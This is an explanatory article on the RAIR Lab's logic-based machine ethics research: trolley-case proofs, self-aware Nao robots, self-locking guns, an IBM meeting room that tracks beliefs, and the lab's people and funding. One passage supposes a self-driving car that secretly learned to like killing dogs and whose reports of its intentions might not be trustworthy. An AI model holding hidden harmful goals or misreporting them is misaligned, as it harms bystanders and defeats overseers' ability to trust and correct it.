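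Nothing in the stored knowledge forbids either act. Each death has a value of −1, so one death instead of two is an improvement of 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The programmers also wrote in an obligation to save P1 and P2. The program uses its rule for obligations to derive an intention to save them, and it finds no intention to kill P3.

Only the fourth condition separates the cases. To test whether P3's death is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions P3 and checks whether the other two still survive. In the first case, switching the trolley still saves them, so P3's death is a side effect. In the second, nobody is left to stop the trolley and the other two die, so P3's death is a means to saving them.

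| | Switching the trolley | Pushing P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | Permitted | Not permitted |

Checking the first and third conditions took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together.

Most defenders of the doctrine would give these same verdicts, and the program can show the reasoning behind them. But the paper calls its test for means "far from perfect". If someone hits a window with a bat, deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window. The window then doesn't break in the test, but only because it has been deleted.

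They also proposed using the conditions to check AI systems built in other ways, including neural networks. This requires knowing what a system intends as well as what it does. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. One was only avoiding the person, but the other had learned to like killing dogs, so only the first satisfies the doctrine. The cars' behaviour alone does not distinguish them, and asking them about their intentions would help only if their answers could be trusted. The proposal therefore leaves unsolved the very hard problem of finding out what a neural network intends, since its intentions are not explicitly listed anywhere.

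The lab later extended the doctrine to allow self-sacrifice. In the original version, people who threw themselves in front of the trolley would be using harm as a means. The new version makes an exception when agents know that the harm will fall only on themselves. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, also sketched a machine that learns good habits by observing people it admires.

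### The robot that had not been silenced

In 2015 the lab received wide press coverage for a test of self-consciousness. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues adapted a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi about pills that make a robot unable to speak. They secretly muted two of three small humanoid robots called Naos, then tapped all three on the head instead of giving them pills.

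A tester asked the robots which pill they had received. Each tried to prove that it had not been given a silencing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It heard itself and recorded that it had spoken. It already had the premise that a silenced robot cannot speak, so on its second attempt it proved that it had not been given the silencing pill, and said so.

The test showed that a physical robot could use a record of its own action in a proof. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a post by a European research project, called the press claims "a gross exaggeration". It pointed out that the robot needed only simple logic and a memory of what it had said. Observing oneself may be necessary for self-consciousness but is not sufficient. Bringsjord agreed that the robots were not conscious, since he believes no machine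 can be. He told Vice that the lab was building a "logical and a mathematical correlate" of self-consciousness.

He also told Vice that the Naos sometimes failed for no reason the lab could find, even after it had verified all the code. This matters more for robot ethics than the dispute about consciousness does, because a fault can make a robot do something even when it has a correct proof that it must not.

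### Guns that lock themselves

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola proposed putting ethical reasoning into guns. They credited a "6-year MURI grant", so the Navy's award seems to have lasted longer than the reported five years.

In their first simulation, a gunman tries to shoot innocent people. The program has a rule against actions that would permanently stop an innocent person from pursuing their goals. It proves that firing would break this rule, finds no exception under double effect, and locks the gun. The proof took less than a second on a laptop. In the second simulation, shooting the gunman will save four police officers. The program took three seconds to prove that it must not lock the gun, which is slow for a gunfight.

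This shooting would pass the test for means. If the program deletes the gunman from the scene, the officers are safe because nobody is attacking them, so his death counts as a side effect. The verdict may well be right, but this reasoning does not explain why it is right.

The simulations also start after the hardest step, which is determining what the gun's holder intends and whether the holder is acting in self-defence. The paper lists knowledge of the person's intentions as a requirement but does not explain how a real gun would get it.

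They did answer two other objections. If criminals bought guns without the software, they said, AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could spot the weapons and intervene. This would turn a safety device for guns into a system of mass surveillance. They also said designers could keep hackers from removing the software by building the controls into the hardware. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that controls at any higher level would be "dangerously brittle".

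The "more" in the paper's title includes cars that shut down when the driver is drunk. Malle had raised a harder version in 2014, in which the drunk driver's child is having a seizure and needs to get to hospital. If there is no other way to get there, a fixed rule against drunk driving gives the wrong answer. This is a reason to give the car deeper reasoning, but the car would also need to know about the child.

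### Objections and replies

Proof search may never finish, since DCEC contains first-order logic. In 2006 the lab estimated that a robot would need at most four million formulas, and said that provers could already handle that many fast enough in a known domain. By 2017 it was only "cautiously optimistic", and suggested storing common patterns of proof for reuse. It also noted that people who verify software face the same problem and usually succeed anyway. The trolley cases used about 40 formulas, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a robot with millions would be. A robot can always stop and ask for help when time runs out, but the medic's patient might bleed to death while it waits.

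People also have to translate each situation into logic by hand. In the trolley cases, they supplied the positions on the track, the value of each life and the duty to save P1 and P2. The MURI team planned software that would turn spoken English into formulas, but a robot also has to cope with things nobody has described to it. The 2017 program could not represent uncertainty, so it could not consider a switch that might jam. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) took up the related problem of how a machine should decide when other machines send it conflicting reports.

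Someone still has to choose the ethical theory. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics*, discussing the Navy's grant, asked which judgments a robot should make and how it should rank competing moral claims. The lab's position has been that it supplies the tools and leaves the choice to others. The 2006 paper suggested mixing theories, with a utilitarian code for painkillers and stricter principles for mercy killing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also defended double effect on the ground that ordinary people's judgments tend to follow it, whatever theory they hold. But applying the doctrine still requires a list of forbidden acts, a value for each outcome and a threshold. A high enough threshold would have ruled out switching the trolley. The gun paper was less neutral, since it called for machines to act ethically even where local laws differ greatly from "standard Occidental ethical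 theories".

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who also worked on military robots, preferred a narrower goal. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he said that giving robots human moral reasoning soon was "not possible". He favoured constraints that let a robot refuse an order in limited settings, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter, where engineers can define the right actions in advance. The 2006 paper similarly advised against using robots in life-or-death situations if experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English. Proof is most useful in settings like Arkin's, where the formulas have a chance of covering what actually happens.

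None of these papers reports a use outside the laboratory. ShadowProver is available as open-source software, but in 2017 the lab still described adding double effect to existing systems as future work. In 2021 the lab called the gun a "blue-sky" idea.

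## Researchers, students and funders, and the lab in 2026

Bringsjord built most of these systems with a few doctoral students at a time, and the lab is still small. In August 2026 the RAIR Lab listed five current members:

- Selmer Bringsjord is the director.
- Bram van Heuveln, the assistant director, studies existential graphs, which are a way of doing logic by drawing, and the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops.
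- Daniel Obolensky leads robotics research. His interests include large language models and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.
- James Oswald is a doctoral student in computer science who works on automated reasoning, modal logic and artificial general intelligence.
- Brandon Rozek, also a doctoral student in computer science, works on automated reasoning and formal methods.

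The RAIR Lab's *The Rensselaer Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning (RAIR) Laboratory* lists Oswald and Rozek as members who joined in 2021. The list was slightly out of date, because RPI's *Computer Science Thesis Defense* (2026) records that Rozek had defended his thesis in March 2026, leaving Oswald as the only doctoral student on it. More people use the lab than the list suggests. RPI's *Cognitive Science Research Focus Areas* also places the Rensselaer Reasoning Group there, a team from several disciplines that studies human and machine reasoning.

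The lab counts 18 doctoral alumni, from 2005 to 2023, and 15 master's alumni. Five of the doctorates date from 2005 to 2010, eight from 2013 to 2017 and five from 2020 to 2023. Twelve were in computer science and six were in cognitive science, the last of them in 2017. Bringsjord had planned a new doctorate in cognitive science when he became chair.

Van Heuveln's interest in robots differed from the lab's. He organised a separate Cognitive Robotics Lab for RPI students, and R&D World's *Cognitive Robotics Lab Launches at Rensselaer* (2011) reported that it had 20 programmable robots. He gave the example of a robot that catches fly balls, which could calculate the ball's path from Newton's laws. People simply keep moving toward the ball, and he found that approach "a heck of a lot more interesting than the computational solution". One student had learned that a robot's view of an object constantly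 shifts by a few pixels, and a robot that acts on proofs has to turn such data into premises.

### Where the students went

The lab lists current jobs for 16 of its 18 doctoral alumni. Five are professors and eight work for companies, including Lockheed Martin and Siemens Healthineers. Several of the 15 master's alumni went to large technology firms, with two each at Amazon and Google.

Paul Bello earned his doctorate in cognitive science in 2005, the year he presented the first robot ethics paper with Arkoudas and Bringsjord. He was the programme officer at ONR for the 2014 MURI award, and he now heads the Interactive Systems Section at the Naval Research Laboratory.

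Micah Clark, who worked on Eddie, finished in 2010 and is now a research professor at Penn State. His teammate Joshua Taylor worked on linking databases in Slate, then on linking systems of logic. His thesis, "Fluid Logics", uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them, to translate proofs from one logic to another. Taylor is now chief scientist at Siege Technologies.

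Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who received his doctorate in 2013, probably did more than any other student to shape the lab's later work. He wrote ShadowProver, the lab's main theorem prover, and co-wrote its main ethics papers from 2017 to 2021. He is now an engineer at Meta working on machine learning, which the lab set out to do without.

John Licato, who finished in 2015, studied analogy. He and Bringsjord coined the term "analogico-deductive reasoning" for forming a hypothesis from a familiar case and then deducing what would follow if it were true, a pattern common in people and rare in machines. Licato also built PAGI World, a simulated physical environment in which researchers can compare AI systems written in almost any programming language. He started a lab on analogy at a university in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and later moved to the University of South Florida.

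Mike Giancola, a co-author of the paper on guns that lock themselves, held that AI agents must be able to justify their decisions. As an intern at Amazon, he worked on helping chatbots recognize indirect requests, as when someone says "it's cold in here" and wants the window shut. This is close to the lab's work on belief and intention, since the chatbot has to infer what the speaker wants. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and became an AI scientist at Charles River Analytics.

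### The money

RPI says Bringsjord has been lead or co-lead investigator on awards totaling more than $27 million. *Selmer Bringsfjord*, a 2024 biography from Global Outlook, gives the total as $28 million. Both figures add up many years of awards, some of which may include money for other universities, so neither is the lab's budget. If the count starts with his arrival at RPI, the average is less than $800,000 a year.

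Neither source divides the total by funder or period. The projects with known sponsors give only a partial breakdown:

| Funder | Work it supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, IBM, Apple, the Luce Foundation and RPI | Brutus.1, 1990s | About $750,000 together |
| ARDA, DTO and IARPA | Slate, from about 2003 | No figure |
| DARPA | Poised-for Learning, from 2004 | $400,000 for the first year, up to $1.2 million over three |
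| Air Force Research Laboratory | The 2006 method for robot ethics | No figure |
| IBM and others | Eddie, 2008 | No figure |
| ONR | The MURI project, from 2014 | $7.5 million reported for all five universities |
| ONR and AFOSR | False-belief reasoning, published in 2019 | No figure |
| AFOSR | Robotics equipment, fiscal 2021 | No figure |

Even with the whole MURI award and both of DARPA's optional years, the known amounts come to less than $10 million, about a third of Bringsjord's total. The sum depends heavily on whether the MURI award is counted in full, since the whole award would make up more than a quarter of that total but RPI received only a share.

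The lab has relied heavily on defence and intelligence agencies since 2002, as the table shows. IBM, whose most ambitious project with RPI was a room, is the main exception.

### A room that keeps track of what people believe

David Ferrucci, Bringsjord's partner on Brutus.1, later led the IBM team that built Watson, a computer system that answers questions in English. IBM gave RPI access to Watson, and Licato led the team that combined it with the university's software in a demonstration called the Brilliant Boardroom.

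In November 2015 IBM and RPI launched the Cognitive and Immersive Systems Laboratory (CISL) in the university's performing arts centre. Hui Su of IBM Research led it. The lab centred on a "Situations Room" that would help groups solve problems together, according to RPI's *IBM Research and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Pioneer Next-Generation Cognitive Environments* (2015). The partners hoped to adapt the room for company boards, designers, medical teams and classes. By August 2016 Su could demonstrate a link between Watson and one of the centre's studios, according to RPI's *Immersive Environments in Action at Rensselaer Research Showcase* (2016).

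RPI's *At the Edge of a Cognitive Space* (2016) describes a typical session. Four people walk in, and their leader asks Watson to bring up their last working session. The computer greets them and displays their materials on three large screens, and the leader zooms in by swiping his hands apart.

The RAIR Lab worked on the harder problem of people at meetings who step out or mishear things, and then act on outdated information. Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, designed a room that would notice this and correct them. Four of the seven authors were from the RAIR Lab and three, including Su, were from IBM.

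The room's microphones send speech to a transcription service. When the text contains a trigger word, IBM's software identifies the speaker's request and a control program carries it out, for example by opening a map on a screen. Another program suggests likely matches for misspelled names in the transcription.

To represent what people think, the room uses DCEC, the lab's language for ethics, without its obligation operator. It has two rules for when to speak up. Here γ is the room, x is a person, and S(γ, x, t, φ) means that the room tells x at time t that φ:

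- False belief: B(γ, t, φ) ∧ B(γ, t, B(x, t, ¬φ)) → S(γ, x, t+Δ, φ)
- Missing belief: B(γ, t, φ) ∧ B(γ, t, ¬B(x, t, φ)) → S(γ, x, t+Δ, φ)

If the room's formulas include φ and that x either believes φ is false or doesn't believe φ, the room soon tells x that φ. Further axioms state that the room perceives everything inside it, while people perceive only what is near them. All of this is common knowledge.

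Peveler and colleagues used these axioms to prove that people can rely on the room. Suppose Ann sees something happen while Bob is out. The proof that she can expect the room to tell him runs as follows:

1. Ann sees the event and sees that Bob is not there, so she knows both facts.
2. She knows that the room perceives everything inside it, so she believes that it has registered both facts too.
3. She knows that people perceive only what is near them, so she believes that the room has worked out that Bob did not see the event.
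4. She knows the rule about missing beliefs, so she believes that the room will tell Bob.

The printed proof has a gap between its last two steps, where it replaces "does not perceive" with "does not believe" without giving a reason. The rule applies when Bob does not believe that the event happened, but the third step shows only that he did not see it, and someone might have phoned him about it. An extra axiom would close the gap, but it would have to rule out every other way of hearing the news.

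They tested the room on a task with two people and three blocks, A, B and C. The first person puts A on B. The second gives the group the goal of putting C on B, then leaves. While he is away, the first person puts A back on the table, changes the goal to putting A on C, and moves A there. The second person returns and tries to take A off C, which makes sense only if he still has the old goal in mind.

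At that point the room showed him the current goal and the one he believed the group had, side by side, with a plan for each. This took about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays. The room had already passed a version of Eddie's false-belief test by correctly inferring, just after the first person put A back on the table, that the absent person still believed A was on B.

The response was fast enough for a meeting, but the example was tiny. Peveler and colleagues also assumed that the room perceives everything correctly, which they acknowledged might not be strictly achievable. If the room misheard a remark, it could wrongly correct someone who had heard it properly.

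A more basic problem with the rule about missing beliefs is that, taken literally, it makes the room give everyone all the information it has and they lack. Hiring is one of the paper's examples of group work, and a committee member who left a hiring discussion because of a conflict of interest would return to a full account of it. A usable room would need rules about who may know what, and DCEC's unused obligation operator would be a natural way to write them.

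In 2018 most of the same researchers proposed extending the idea beyond a single room. Their "tentacular" AI, described in RPI's profile of Bringsjord, would reason and plan by enlisting other agents across a network. In August 2026, RPI's web page *Cognitive and Immersive Systems Laboratory (CISL)* still described the joint lab as a collaboration with IBM.

### Equipment for robots

The lab's next known award was for hardware. The Department of Defense chose Bringsjord's proposal, "Cognitive Robot Manipulation by Visual Question-Answering for Advanced Micro-environments", in its fiscal 2021 competition for university research equipment, and AFOSR handled the grant. Visual question-answering software answers questions about an image, such as whether a cup is behind a box. The title suggests the lab wanted robots to use such answers when handling objects.

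Universities submitted 742 proposals to the programme requesting $297 million, an average of about $400,000 each, and the Department of Defense awarded $50 million. The department's list of winners does not include the amount of Bringsjord's grant. According to the trade journalist Jack Browne, the programme covers equipment costing between $50,000 and $1.5 million.

### Research and views in 2025 and 2026

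The lab's 2017 program for double effect could not represent uncertainty. Rozek's thesis, *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty* (2026), covers planning by an agent that has no probabilities but can judge some things more likely than others. Earlier methods compared whole situations. Rozek noted that people such as intelligence analysts and judges often weigh individual facts instead, and he designed a framework, QUGAF, that gives each fact its own level of belief. The framework draws on Roderick Chisholm's theory of knowledge.

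QUGAF translates an uncertain problem into STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems that lists what each action requires and changes. Existing planning programs can then solve the translated problem. Rozek proved the translation sound, so any plan that solves the translated problem also solves the original.

Another part of the thesis looks for the plan whose possible failures are as surprising as possible. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a room that is probably unlocked:

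1. The algorithm plans for the likeliest case, so the robot walks straight in.
2. It looks for a counterexample, a case in which this plan fails. The door might be locked, which would be only mildly surprising.
3. It adds this case to the problem and plans again. The robot now takes the key first.
4. It repeats the search. If the new plan fails only when the lock is broken, which would be very surprising, and no plan can do better, it stops.

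Rozek proved that this method finds the best plan in this sense. In his experiments, it outperformed a simpler method that finds acceptable plans one level of surprise at a time.

He also applied the idea to working out what other agents want. His program starts with a list of possible goals and rejects those that do not fit the agent's actions, assuming the agent plans as well as it can. The lab's proposed gun would need something like this, but a frightened person may not plan well, and the program can only choose among the listed goals. Rozek also names planning under ethical constraints as an interest.

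Large language models have a smaller place in the lab's published plans. Obolensky is the only current member who lists them as an interest, and he does not say in his entry whether he combines them with a theorem prover. The combination would make sense for the lab, since a language model could do the translation into formulas that people did by hand for Slate. But the model could drop details too, as happened with the amount of iridium.

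Arkoudas, a former collaborator of Bringsjord's, has studied language models more directly, though not as part of the lab. His 2025 paper with Batzoglou, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, introduced ProofGrid, a set of tests in which models write proofs, check them and fill in missing parts. Arkoudas had once hoped to build a machine that prepared its own proofs as it read.

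Bringsjord still teaches logic-based AI at RPI and is preparing a book on whether AI will match or exceed human intelligence. He expects machines to do much of people's paid work better than people can, but says he has deduced that the human mind will always be superior. He has argued that minds "hypercompute", meaning they can solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. No experiment could confirm this, because a person can be tested on only finitely many programs, and an ordinary computer could store the right answers to all of them.
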